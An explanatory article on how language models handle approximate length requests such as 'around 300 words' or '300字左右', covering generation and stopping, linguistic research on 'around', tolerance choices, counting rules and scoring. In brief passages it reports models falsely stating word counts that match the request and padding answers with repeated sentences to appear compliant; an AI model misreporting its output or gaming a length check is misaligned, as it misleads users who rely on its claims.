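# How language models follow approximate length instructions

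## What happens when a model is asked for around 300 words

People often give language models an approximate length, as in "Write around 300 words on street trees" or the Chinese "300字左右". These requests combine a number, called the target, with an approximator, a word that signals leeway ("about", "around" or "roughly" in English; 左右, 大约 or 约 in Chinese). The target is usually in words in English requests and in characters in Chinese ones. The answer is often clearly shorter than the target (undershooting) or clearly longer (overshooting).

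How much a missed word count matters depends on who asked. A student with a 300-word assignment may lose marks for handing in 220. An editor filling a gap on a page can trim a 320-word piece, but a 240-word piece leaves empty space. Someone pasting the answer into a form with a character limit loses whatever runs over. Benchmark builders, who write the standard tests researchers use to compare models, need a rule that a program can apply, and "around 300 words" is too vague for that. Companies that run models also care about length, because longer answers take more computing. *BeLLMan* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that requests shorter summaries when servers are busy, which cut energy use during congestion by about a quarter.

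### Tokens and stopping

Models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text that each have an assigned number. *Tokens*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, splits the three words of "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens: "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. The number of tokens in a text also depends on its language. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimates roughly 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character, but warns that models differ. At those rates, 300 Chinese characters are about 180 tokens, while 300 English words, at five or six characters each including the space, are roughly 450 to 540.

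A model writes one token at a time. It takes the request and whatever it has already written, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. One token in the vocabulary is an end marker. Developers train most models to produce it when an answer is complete, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and the simplest way to run a model is to stop when it appears. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account, also describes generation as next-token prediction repeated until the end marker appears.

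A little notation shows where the target can and can't have an effect. Let h(t) be the probability that the end marker comes at step t, given that the answer has not ended earlier. The probability that the answer ends at exactly step T is then

P(T) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(T − 1)] × h(T).

This formula doesn't contain the number 300, and T counts tokens, not words. The request can influence length only through h, because the model bases each prediction on text that includes the request. If h were constant at 1 in 400, answers would average 400 tokens, but more than a fifth of them would end within the first 100. To end near a target length, a model has to keep h very low for a long stretch and then raise it in the right place, which requires some estimate of how far along it is.

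The software can also impose a maximum number of tokens, which cuts off an answer that reaches it but doesn't give the model a length to aim for. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for an answer that finished naturally ("end_turn"), one that reached the maximum ("max_tokens") and one that the model declined to give ("refusal"). None of these codes shows whether the answer is the length the user wanted.

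### What stands in for a word count

Nothing in this loop keeps a reliable count of words. The software could easily count tokens, but it doesn't usually feed the count back to the model. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) says models often miss the requested length because they "cannot reliably keep an internal token count". *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people don't track the exact count while composing either. People can, however, check the counter in a text editor.

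Models do carry some information about length. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of several models while they shortened single sentences, then trained a small separate network to predict from that activity how many tokens the model had written so far. For one of the models, Llama-2-7B, the network could predict this almost perfectly from activity in an early layer (an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect). Scaling a few of the units involved made the summaries longer or shorter. But these outputs were only one sentence long, much shorter than 300 words.

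*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, fitted to predict how many tokens of an answer were still to come. On school maths problems answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average error was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. A similar probe predicted the answer's total length from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with an error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the constant guess. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283.

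So a fairly small model contains a rough estimate of how much text is left. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the model uses that estimate in normal writing. The maths problems also didn't specify a length, so the estimate reflected how long such a solution tends to be rather than how far the text was from a length set by a user.

Some systems extend or replace the basic loop. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before its answer. It can draft and count there, so later tokens can depend on the written count. Diffusion models start with every position undecided and refine them together instead of writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes such a model answering a request for two sentences on photosynthesis. The model roughly fixed the length before it settled on the words. After one refinement step, it had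 marked every position beyond the 55th as empty, and the finished answer took 50 tokens.

When the Claude 3 models were current, Anthropic's *Reducing latency* told developers that word limits worked less well than limits on sentences or paragraphs, because models count tokens. The November 2026 version no longer includes that advice. Its removal is consistent with newer models handling word counts better, but is only weak evidence of it.

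### One request from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks a model to "write around 300 words on why cities plant street trees." The software splits the request into tokens and adds markers that show where the user's turn ends. "Around" and "300" are ordinary tokens, like "trees", and don't set a parameter or start a counter.

A reasoning model first writes out its working, which may include a plan such as four paragraphs of 75 words. Other models start the answer at once. The model writes a paragraph on shade, then one on stormwater, then one on what the trees cost to maintain. The third paragraph happens to end with a sentence that sounds like a conclusion, which makes the end marker a probable next token. The software picks it, and generation stops with the code for a natural finish. When the user pastes the text into a word processor, the count is 247 words.

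The same request might give 290 words on one run and 330 on the next. Reddy and colleagues had the model Gemma-3 summarise each of 100 research papers 100 times, with no length instruction and a low randomness setting. Most summaries fell between about 25% below and 38% above the median length for their paper. These runs don't measure how well the model follows a length instruction, but they do show that a single short answer is weak evidence of how long its answers usually are.

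### Four ways to miss

Several quite different faults could have produced those 247 words. The examples that follow are all invented.

Misreading means that the model takes the request to allow a different range from the one the user meant. For example, an editor asks for around 300 words and would accept 280 to 320. The model's working contains the line "limit 300, stay safely under", and it writes 235 words, as planned, so the error is in the range rather than the count. The next section discusses what range "around" should allow. The wording of a request may affect how the model interprets it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) held the model, the task and the checking program fixed, and found that changing only the phrasing of the instruction can change compliance. However, it tested exact word counts, a keyword to include once and a stated range of 8 to 12 words, not approximate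 requests. A change in compliance also doesn't show what range the model was aiming for.

A model miscounts when it aims at the right range but misjudges how much it has written. For example, a student might ask for around 300 words and receive 228, followed by the line "Word count: 301". The model may not have counted anything to produce that figure. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to report the length of their own answers in *LIFEBENCH*, a test of length instructions in English and Chinese. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported lengths that matched the request even when the text did not.

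A model can also fall back on a habitual length for a type of text, so that the requested length has little effect. For example, an applicant asks for a cover letter of around 150 words and gets 310. The same request gives 320 words with no target and 340 with a target of "around 500". Such habits plausibly come from training. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, reviews earlier work in which the end marker seemed to introduce an implicit counter that kept outputs to the lengths seen in training. It also reviews work in which image models trained on long captions kept writing after they had covered everything relevant. It is unclear whether the same thing happens with cover letters.

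Finally, the model may be unable to write that much, or it may stop early or refuse even though it could write more. For example, a user might ask for a story of around 8,000 words and get 1,900, with an offer to continue. This happens mostly with long targets. Zhang and colleagues found that early stops and refusals rose sharply in models from early 2025 and before when requests went beyond 4,096 words. At 300 words, the cause is more likely to be outside the model. A developer who confuses tokens with words might cap answers at 300 tokens, which would cut English answers off well short of 300 words. The developer can identify this mistake immediately from the stop code.

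The other causes are harder to tell apart. A 240-word answer could result from misreading, miscounting or habit, and two of these can act together or partly cancel each other out. Separating them requires more runs with a different number or wording.

### Exact, bounded and approximate requests

Researchers mostly test requests that specify exactly which lengths comply. For example, Zhang and colleagues told models that an answer's length must be "equal to", "at most" or "at least" a given number of words. The table compares these three types with the approximate request.

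| Type of request | English | Chinese | Lengths that comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | exactly 300 words | 正好300字 | 300 only |
| Upper-bound | at most 300 words | 不超过300字 | 300 or fewer |
| Lower-bound | at least 300 words | 至少300字 | 300 or more |
| Approximate | around 300 words | 300字左右 | from 300 − a to 300 + b, with a and b unstated |

A request for around 300 words has an unstated tolerance, which is how far below or above the target an answer can fall and still comply. People usually express tolerance as a percentage. A tolerance of 10% either way would allow 270 to 330 words. An approximate request is therefore most like a range request, such as "write 450 to 500 words", except that the user doesn't state either end.

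It is risky to apply results from one type of length instruction to another. An answer of 12 words satisfies "at most 300 words" and one of 2,000 words satisfies "at least 300 words", but neither is around 300. An answer of 297 words fails both "exactly 300 words" and "at least 300 words", yet few people who asked for around 300 would complain about it. In *LIFEBENCH*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 97.0 points out of 100 on upper-bound requests, 72.6 on lower-bound ones and 49.1 on exact ones, with the same tasks and targets. The upper-bound score is not evidence that the model could hit a target, because a model can get a high score by stopping early.

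The wording of a length instruction can change the length of the answer as well as how it is graded. Reddy and colleagues tried three phrasings on Gemma-3, and "in exactly N words" brought the summaries closest to the target. A model may therefore do better on "exactly 300" than on "around 300", even if both are graded with the same tolerance.

Most of the published evidence comes from exact and bounded requests. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) counts a violation only when an answer exceeds its limit, so answers that fall short don't count as violations. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, includes "around N words" among its instruction types but doesn't state how close to N an answer must be. No known study isolates "around N" in both English and Chinese.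 It is still a hypothesis that models misread words like "around", and results from exact or bounded tests can only suggest how models handle approximate requests.

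## Deciding which lengths count as around 300 words

To say that a model misread "around 300 words", you first have to decide which lengths the request allows. Dictionaries don't attach a percentage to "around", and most people who type it haven't chosen one. Linguists and psychologists have studied how people understand such words, but the most relevant studies concern statements of fact ("around 300 people came") or numbers on their own, not requests for text. These studies can help in choosing a sensible range for a 300-word piece, but they can't prove that the range is right.

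### A model of "around"

*Dimensions for automatic interpretation of approximate numerical expressions* (Lefort, Zibetti and colleagues, 2017) describes one account in which "around" gives a number a fixed range, reaching halfway to the next equally round number on either side. "About 400" covers 350 to 450 because 400 is a multiple of 100, but "about 430" covers only 425 to 435 because 430 is just a multiple of 10. By the same rule, "around 300" would cover 250 to 350 and "around 250" would cover 245 to 255. This can't be right, because a text of 260 words would then count as around 300 but not as around 250.

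Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, reject any fixed range. They point out that if 19 counts as around 30, then 18 seems to count too, whereas "between 20 and 30" has a sharp edge. In their model, "x is around n" is true if x lies within some distance y of n, and the speaker leaves y unstated. The listener has to guess x and y together. Each combination of a value k for x and a distance i for y starts with the probability P(x = k) × P(y = i). The sentence rules out every combination in which k is further than i from n. Adding up the combinations that remain for each k gives

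P(x = k, given "around n") ∝ P(x = k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a final division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor is how likely the value k was before the listener heard the sentence. The second is the chance that the unstated distance is large enough to reach k. More of the possible distances reach values near n than values further away, so values near n become more likely.

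To apply this to 300, suppose that y is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 (distances invented for this example), and that all whole numbers from 240 to 360 were equally likely beforehand. Six of these distances are large enough to include 295 (all but 0), but only three are large enough to include 335 (40, 50 and 60).

| Number | Distances that reach it | Chance that the number described is in this row | Chance that y reaches a given number in this row |
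| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 7 of 7 | 2% | 100% |
| 290–299 or 301–310 | 6 of 7 | 28% | 86% |
| 280–289 or 311–320 | 5 of 7 | 23% | 71% |
| 270–279 or 321–330 | 4 of 7 | 19% | 57% |
| 260–269 or 331–340 | 3 of 7 | 14% | 43% |
| 250–259 or 341–350 | 2 of 7 | 9% | 29% |
| 240–249 or 351–360 | 1 of 7 | 5% | 14% |

The first four rows add up to 72%, which is the probability that the number lies within 30 of 300. If only multiples of ten were possible, it would be 76%. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) uses that simplification in an example. After "around 40 persons attended", 40 has a probability of 20%, 30 and 50 have 16% each, and the probabilities fall to 4% at 0 and 80.

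The 72% depends heavily on the assumption that y never exceeds 60. In their illustration, Égré and colleagues let y be anything from 0 to n, which for 300 would put only 19% of the probability within 30. The model therefore can't be used to set a tolerance. It does predict that "around 300" raises the probability of the nearer of two values relative to the other, whatever the starting probabilities. In the example, 310 and 340 start out equally likely, and 310 becomes twice as likely as 340. "Between 240 and 360" would leave them equally likely.

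### From statements to requests

Égré and colleagues built their model for a speaker who doesn't know the exact number, such as a guest estimating how many people were at a party. They set aside cases where the speaker knows the number but the exact figure doesn't matter, such as a teacher who says "around 30" about a class of 29 students. A user who asks for around 300 words is in neither position, because the text doesn't exist yet and has no length to know or estimate. The user leaves some leeway because several lengths would do, or because hitting 300 exactly seems too much to ask.

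This makes the first factor in the formula awkward, because P(x = k) would be the chance that the writer produces k words regardless of the request, and a model's habit of writing 240 words shouldn't make 240 a better answer. The second factor carries over more easily, as the chance that the user's unstated tolerance is wide enough to include a text of k words (the last column of the table). With the invented distances, a 330-word answer has a 57% chance of being acceptable, and a 300-word answer is certain to be. So a writer who can control length should aim for 300 rather than treat every length in the range as equally good.

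The model also uses a range that extends equally far above and below 300 words, which may not suit a given request. For example, the editor with a gap to fill would probably prefer 330 words to 270.

### The ranges people give

In *Natural language of uncertainty*, Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read statements such as "Roughly 25% of Canadians are Protestant" and give the smallest and largest values the phrase could mean. The 6,038 usable ranges covered 16 wordings, including numbers without a word like "about". "About", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" produced ranges of similar width, so there is little reason to give each word its own tolerance in English.

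Of the ranges for "around", 42% were narrower than rounding alone would suggest. Ferson and colleagues had expected "about 2300" to cover at least 2,250 to 2,350, because any number in that range rounds to 2,300. By the same logic, "around 300" should cover at least 250 to 350. The ranges also varied widely from person to person.

Lefort and colleagues gave 146 French-speaking adults 24 numbers without context and asked for the minimum and maximum values they associated with "about x" for each. These are some of the averages, with percentages calculated from them.

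| Number | Average minimum | Average maximum | Distance from the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 132 | 167 | −12% to +12% |
| 200 | 172 | 233 | −14% to +16% |
| 400 | 358 | 439 | −11% to +10% |
| 440 | 419 | 457 | −5% to +4% |
| 500 | 459 | 541 | −8% to +8% |
| 1,000 | 878 | 1,131 | −12% to +13% |
| 8,000 | 7,424 | 8,515 | −7% to +6% |

Lefort and colleagues didn't test 300. The midpoint between their results for 200 and 400 would be a range of about 265 to 336, or roughly 12% either way. This is only a rough guide, because they warn that the averages don't represent a typical answer, and nobody told the participants what they were measuring.

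The results for 400 and 440 suggest that one percentage may not suit every target. Participants allowed about half as much leeway for 440 as for 400, presumably because a speaker who says 440 seems to care about the tens. A tolerance of 10% fits "around 400 words" well but looks generous for "around 440 words". Most of the ranges (79%) were close to symmetrical, though fewer were for numbers like 440 and 4,730.

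### Whether a plain "300 words" is already approximate

Many users ask for "300 words" without saying "around". If people take round numbers as approximate anyway, "around" adds little, and a model that treats the two requests alike isn't making a mistake.

Linguists disagree about whether people read round numbers as approximate by default. Manfred Krifka argues that listeners prefer the approximate reading. They know that a speaker who wants to convey "somewhere from 39 to 42" will naturally pick 40, the simplest number in that range. An approximate statement is also more likely to be true. Mira Ariel argues that people read all numbers as precise by default. In her view, the next number always has its own name, so 30 can't also cover 31, and speakers who want a range add a word like "about".

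Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, tested the two views on native speakers of American English. In one experiment with 236 participants, a character said, for example, "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl." Participants then judged whether, according to that character, there were 27–33 marbles. Some of the sentences had "about" or "exactly" before the number, and half the participants saw numbers such as 32 instead of 30. People accepted the range 86% of the time after "about", 10% after a bare number and 6% after "exactly". They accepted it only slightly more often for bare round numbers than for bare numbers such as 32.

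This experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because practice questions had taught participants to accept a range after "about" and reject it after "exactly". Katzir and Ariel therefore repeated it with 234 new participants, no practice questions and the phrase "close to 30" in place of the range. Acceptance after a bare number rose to 37%, compared with 87% after "about" and 21% after "exactly". Acceptance still did not differ clearly between round and sharp numbers.

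Krifka's view did get some support when 420 people judged instead whether a number was "a reasonable description" of a slightly different one. They were more forgiving of round numbers. But when another 420 judged whether the speaker was right, only 15% accepted a number that was off by three. People seem to know that speakers round numbers off, but not to use that knowledge when they work out what a speaker meant.

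All these experiments used countable objects in quantities from 20 to 92, and gave participants no reason to care about the quantity. Katzir and Ariel suggest that people may interpret measurements more loosely than counts. They cite a study by Beltrama and Schwarz in which 35–45% of participants accepted a round figure like 200 for a true value of 207.06. It is unclear whether people treat text length as a count or a measurement, because words are countable but hardly anyone counts them one by one.

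For testing models, the size of the change that "about" makes matters more than which side of the argument is right. A result for "write 300 words" may not hold for "write around 300 words", because removing "around" changes the request.

### How models read numbers and vague words

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) compared people with three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a typical prompt, Daniel has bought an electric kettle, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and Daniel names a price. The model estimates how likely it is that the kettle really cost that amount, or some other amount. For each stated price, the researchers subtracted the probability of a slightly different price, up to $3 away, from the probability of the exact price. The human answers came from a 2014 study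 by Kao and colleagues.

People leaned slightly towards exact readings of sharp prices such as $51, while the models leaned strongly towards exact readings of round prices such as $50. Katzir and Ariel's participants read round and sharp numbers in much the same way, which makes the human benchmark less clear. But neither study found that people read round numbers more exactly than sharp ones, so the models look odd compared with the people in either study.

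Ignorance of prices didn't seem to be the problem, since the models' estimates of what such items usually cost correlated with people's at 0.89 or higher. Giving the models a worked example of reasoning about what a speaker is trying to convey brought their interpretations closer to people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved the most, with its correlation rising from 0.37 to 0.60.

These models are now old, and the test used prices without an approximator such as "around". A model that interprets "$50" as exactly $50 might still interpret "around $50" correctly.

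In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten words for degree, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage. With randomness turned off, the ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 70%. When Tabach asked for specific percentages instead, the model set them correctly.

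Tabach had no human answers for comparison, so the merging isn't necessarily an error. A model that treated "about", "around" and "roughly" alike would match the people in Ferson and colleagues' study. The effect of context is more worrying, because when the prompt included the current percentage, that number affected the answer far more than the choice of word did. When the starting value was 75%, the median answer was 80% for all ten words. If approximators behave in the same way, other details in a prompt, such as the type of text, could easily outweigh the difference between "around 300" and "at most 300". Degree words aren't approximators, though, so this is a guess until someone tests it on length requests.

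### Tolerances already in use

Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) do state a tolerance in *UNSPECIFIC*, a benchmark for following long lists of writing instructions. They instruct the grading model to accept an answer to "about N words" or "approximately N words" only if its word count is within 10% of N. They don't explain why they chose 10%, but it is close to the ranges that Lefort and colleagues collected for round numbers of this size.

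The same paper uses "around" more loosely in its own descriptions. It describes both its test articles and its base articles as having around 500 words. However, the prompt for the test articles was "Restrict the length of output to 500 words", which sets an upper limit, and the template for the base articles asks for 400 words, which isn't about 500 by the paper's own grading rule. Anyone who reuses published results should therefore check the prompt to see whether the request was approximate.

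Universities also use the 10% figure, especially in Britain, where many departments overlook an essay that runs up to 10% over the word limit. Some departments allow 10% either way, others deduct marks for any excess, and they differ on whether footnotes and references count. These limits are usually maximums, so the 10% is the excess a department tolerates and doesn't define "around".

Chinese exams use both minimum and approximate lengths. The essay in the gaokao, the university entrance exam, usually has to be 不少于800字, at least 800 characters. Deductions for shorter essays enforce that minimum, so they don't show how far below 800 an essay could fall if the required length were 800字左右, about 800 characters. The HSK, a Chinese test for foreign learners, has used 左右 in tasks such as writing a text of 80字左右 or a summary of 400字左右. The task wording doesn't specify how far, as a percentage,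 the length can vary.

### The Chinese expressions

Several common Chinese length expressions look similar but set quite different limits.

| Expression | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 左右 | 300字左右 | around 300 characters; comes after the number and unit |
| 大约 | 大约300字 | around 300 characters; comes before the number |
| 约 | 约300字 | the same, but shorter and more typical of writing |
| 以内 | 300字以内 | no more than 300 characters |
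| 不少于 | 不少于300字 | no fewer than 300 characters |

左右 literally means "left and right", which fits a range on both sides of the target but doesn't imply that the range extends equally far in each direction. People sometimes use two approximators together, as in 大约300字左右. Careful editors consider this redundant, and it isn't a reliable sign that the user would accept a wider range.

以内 is the easiest of these to get wrong in translation. It is often translated as "within", but 300字以内 means at most 300 characters, not within some distance of 300. A text of 320 characters breaks that limit, though it would probably be fine for 300字左右 ("around 300 characters"). A text of exactly 300 characters complies, at least by the definition in China's Civil Code, which counts the number itself as part of 以内.

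None of the ranges above came from Chinese speakers, and Ferson and colleagues say that each language needs its own study. Chinese readers might allow more or less leeway for 左右 than English readers do for "around", and the three Chinese approximators might differ from one another. Using 10% in both languages makes scores easier to compare, but the two requests may not mean the same thing.

### Fixing a tolerance before a test

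No single tolerance is correct, so the tester has to choose one and be able to defend it. The following procedure keeps the results from influencing that choice.

1. Write down the exact request, including the approximator, the unit and the language. Don't assume that "300 words", "around 300 words" and "300字左右" share a tolerance.
2. Look for a rule that already applies, such as a course handbook or a publisher's brief. If a form cuts off text at a certain length, treat that as a separate maximum that no tolerance can override.
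3. If there is no rule, ask several people who would use the text for the shortest and longest versions they would accept. Do this before they see any answers from a model. Then take the median of the shortest lengths and the median of the longest.
4. If there is nobody to ask, use 10% either way for round targets of a few hundred words, and describe it as a convention. Consider 5% for targets like 440.
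5. Convert the percentages into whole words or characters and decide whether the end points count. For a target of 125 words, 10% either way gives 112.5 to 137.5, so answers of 113 to 137 words pass.
6. Record all this before generating any answers, and keep the length of every answer so that other people can apply a different tolerance.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose the shortest pieces that nine editors would accept are 250, 260, 270, 270, 280, 280, 285, 290 and 295 words long. The median is 280. If the median of their longest acceptable lengths is 330, every length from 280 to 330 is acceptable to at least five of the nine. The tolerance is then about 7% below the target and 10% above it. The third step does with real answers what the last column of the first table did with invented distances. In that table, lengths from 270 to 330 had at least an even chance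 of being acceptable.

The order of these steps matters because a small change in tolerance can change the success rate a lot. Suppose three runs of the street-tree request produce answers of 247, 290 and 330 words. With a tolerance of 5%, only the 290-word answer passes. With 10%, the 330-word answer also passes, and with 20% all three do. A tester who chose the tolerance after seeing these lengths could report a success rate of 33%, 67% or 100% for the same model. Reporting the results at 5% and 20% next to the main figure shows readers how much the success rate depends on the tolerance.

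## Counting the words and scoring the answer

Once a tester has chosen a tolerance, a program can count the words in an answer and check whether the total falls within it. But two sensible ways of counting can differ by more than 10% on the same Chinese text, enough to take up the whole tolerance above or below the target. The scoring rule also matters. If the request is for around 300 words, a 360-word answer gets no credit under one published rule and full credit under another.

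### Splitting at spaces

The simplest word counter splits the text at spaces, tabs and line breaks, and counts the pieces. For example, it counts five words in "Street trees cool the pavement." This works well for plain English prose, where the total is usually close to a word processor's.

The errors come from symbols that have spaces around them but aren't words. Many chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a heading starts with one or more hash signs and a bullet point often starts with a hyphen. A program that reads the raw text counts each bullet's hyphen or heading's group of hash signs as a word, so 12 bullet points add 12 words to the count. A dash with a space on each side also adds one.

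Other counters split some words into smaller pieces. *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025), a study of exact word counts, used the word_tokenize function from the language-processing toolkit NLTK and left out punctuation. That function splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", so a text with many contractions can get a higher word count than it would in a word processor.

Counting words by splitting at spaces doesn't work for Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. A 300-character paragraph with no spaces counts as one word, so a tester who reuses an English counter will score every Chinese answer as almost 100% too short. That mistake is obvious, but mistakes in text that mixes Chinese, English and numbers are much easier to miss.

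### Counting mixed text

Chinese targets are in characters (字) and English ones are in words, so Zhang and colleagues needed one rule that also covered text mixing the two languages. They count each Chinese character and each English word as one, and ignore punctuation. "Street trees" counts as two, and its Chinese translation, 行道树, counts as three.

Their paper gives two search patterns for this. The first, `[\u4e00-\u9fff]`, finds any character in the main Chinese block of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The second, `\b[a-zA-Z0-9']+\b`, finds unbroken runs of Latin letters, digits and apostrophes. According to the paper, hyphenated words count once, but the second pattern stops at a hyphen, so it counts "well-known" as two words. If an answer has 262 words when counted by spaces and 12 of them are compounds like "well-known", the pattern counts 274. With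 a target of 300 words and a tolerance of 10%, the answer passes only under the pattern's count.

The `\b` at each end causes a less visible error. It stands for a word boundary, which the documentation for Python's *re* module defines as the point where a word character meets something else. By default, word characters include the letters and digits of every script, including Chinese characters. In 在2026年 ("in 2026") there is no boundary between 在 and 2, so the pattern skips the year. It also skips "café", because é isn't in the pattern's list and there is no boundary between f and é. Switching on the module's ASCII option makes the pattern count such numbers. These errors affect the published scores only if Zhang and colleagues ran the pattern exactly as printed, in Python and with the default settings.

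An invented sentence shows how far counting rules can diverge:

`在2026年，这座城市种了500棵 street trees，效果**很好**。`

It means "In 2026 this city planted 500 street trees, with very good results", and the double asterisks are Markdown for bold type. The table gives the sentence's length under six rules, first on its own and then with the heading `## 行道树` above it.

| Counting rule | Sentence alone | With the heading |
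| --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces between spaces | 3 | 5 |
| The patterns from *LIFEBENCH*, run in Python with default settings | 15 | 18 |
| Chinese characters plus runs of Latin letters or digits | 17 | 20 |
| The same, plus punctuation marks | 20 | 23 |
| Every letter, digit, Chinese character and punctuation mark | 34 | 37 |
| The same, plus the Markdown marks | 38 | 43 |

The third row counts 13 Chinese characters, two numbers and two English words, following the method Zhang and colleagues describe. Their patterns, however, leave both numbers out of the count. The last two rows count every letter of "street trees" separately, as an online form with a character limit would.

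In ordinary Chinese prose, the count depends most on whether punctuation is included. One mark for every eight characters adds about 12%. Suppose an answer to a request for 300字左右 ("about 300 characters") has 265 Chinese characters and 35 punctuation marks. The total is exactly 300 with punctuation, but only 265 without it, which is below a range of 270 to 330. Word processors don't all treat Chinese punctuation alike, so the best rule is the one used by the program in which the user will check the text.

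Every part of a system has to count length by the same rule. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, describes a program that reads the requests in a Chinese prompt, such as those on length, format and required words, then checks the model's answer and has the model rewrite any answer that fails. At first, both the checker and the part of the program that controlled length during writing counted punctuation. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the program raised the number of fully compliant answers by 81 out of 329. Yuan then corrected the checker, partly by dropping punctuation from its count, and the gain fell to 54, which Yuan attributes to the mismatch between the two counts. Once both ignored punctuation, the gain rose to 75.

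The following Python function avoids most of the problems above.

```python
import re

UNIT = re.compile(
    r"[〇\u3400-\u9fff\U00020000-\U0003ffff]"
    r"|[A-Za-zÀ-ɏ0-9]+(?:['’.,-][A-Za-zÀ-ɏ0-9]+)*"
)

def count(text):
    return len(UNIT.findall(text))
```

The first line of the pattern finds Chinese characters, including rare ones and the zero 〇 in dates such as 二〇二六年, which the range in *LIFEBENCH* leaves out. The second line finds words and numbers, and keeps "well-known", "don't", "café" and "3.5" whole. The function gives 17 for the example sentence and 20 with the heading. It still counts the numerals in a numbered list and splits web addresses, so it works best if the tester removes such things first.

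### Which text belongs to the answer

A chatbot may open with "Here's a short piece on street trees" and close with "Word count: 301" or an offer to revise. Such lines shouldn't count, because the user will delete them before using the text, and they can easily add 20 words. The reasoning a model writes before its answer shouldn't count either. Akinfaderin and colleagues had models number the words of a draft before writing the final version, and measured only the text inside the final-answer tags.

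Whether to count headings depends on the purpose. An editor filling a gap on a page has to count the heading because it takes up space, while a course handbook may leave the title out of an essay's word count. For a test, it is usually enough to pick one rule and apply it to every answer.

Repeated text is a more serious problem, because a model can reach a target by writing the same sentence twice. Yuan therefore also measured an "effective body", which leaves out remarks addressed to the user and exact copies of earlier sentences. On 72 prompts with a length request, the model's rewritten answers met the request 62 times by the ordinary count and 55 times by the effective body. The original answers met it 11 times by the ordinary count and 12 times by the effective body. So repetition and pleasantries can make an answer appear to meet a request when it doesn't. The results don't show how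 well models follow approximate requests in particular, because the prompts came from a system that also handles upper and lower bounds, and Yuan doesn't publish the tolerance for "about N".

### "300 words" in Chinese

A user who types "Write 300 words in Chinese about street trees" could mean 300 characters, 300 Chinese words, or the Chinese equivalent of a 300-word English text. HanyuGuide's *Chinese Word Counter* gives the example of 学习中文 ("study Chinese"), which has four characters but about two words. The tool can only estimate the number of words because it uses a dictionary to find word boundaries, which can be ambiguous. At 1.5 to 2 characters per word, 300 Chinese words would take 450 to 600 characters, so a 300-character answer would be the right length under the first reading but a third to a half too short under the second. A translation of 300 English words also usually runs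 well past 300 characters.

For Chinese text, software mostly counts each character as a word. In *How can I check the pure chinese character word count?*, Mars-gcorespublishin asked the translation platform Crowdin how to exclude code from the word count of a Chinese text. According to the reply, Crowdin counts each Chinese character as one word, and the total may include markup, depending on the file format.

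Benchmarks do much the same. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test of instruction following in 23 languages, counts words in languages that use spaces and characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It also includes English instructions that require an answer in another language, such as a response of 60 to 80 words in Zulu. If the required language is Chinese and the same counting rule applies, "60 to 80 words" becomes 60 to 80 characters. A model that wrote 70 Chinese words, perhaps 120 characters, would fail because the request was ambiguous.

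Someone writing a new test can avoid this by using 字 or "Chinese characters" in the prompt. With existing answers, it is fairer to count both ways and record a definite miss only if the answer fails under every reasonable reading.

### Measuring the distance from the target

The basic measure is length deviation:

length deviation = (output length − target) ÷ target

If the target is 300 words, a 240-word answer deviates by −60 ÷ 300, or −20%, and a 360-word answer deviates by +20%. The sign shows whether the answer is too short or too long. Absolute percentage deviation drops the sign, so both answers get 20%. Akinfaderin and colleagues averaged this figure over repeated runs.

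Averaging signed deviations can hide errors completely, because undershooting and overshooting cancel out. If the target is 300 words, the deviations of a 240-word answer and a 360-word answer average 0%, the same as for two answers of 300 words. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example with a target of 64 words, where the deviations of an empty answer and a 128-word answer also average 0%. Averaging absolute deviations instead gives 20% for the first pair and 100% for the second.

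The signed deviation is still worth keeping, because the absolute deviation doesn't show whether answers were too long or too short. If ten answers have an average absolute deviation of 18% and an average signed deviation of −18%, none of them was too long, which is the first clue to why they missed the target length.

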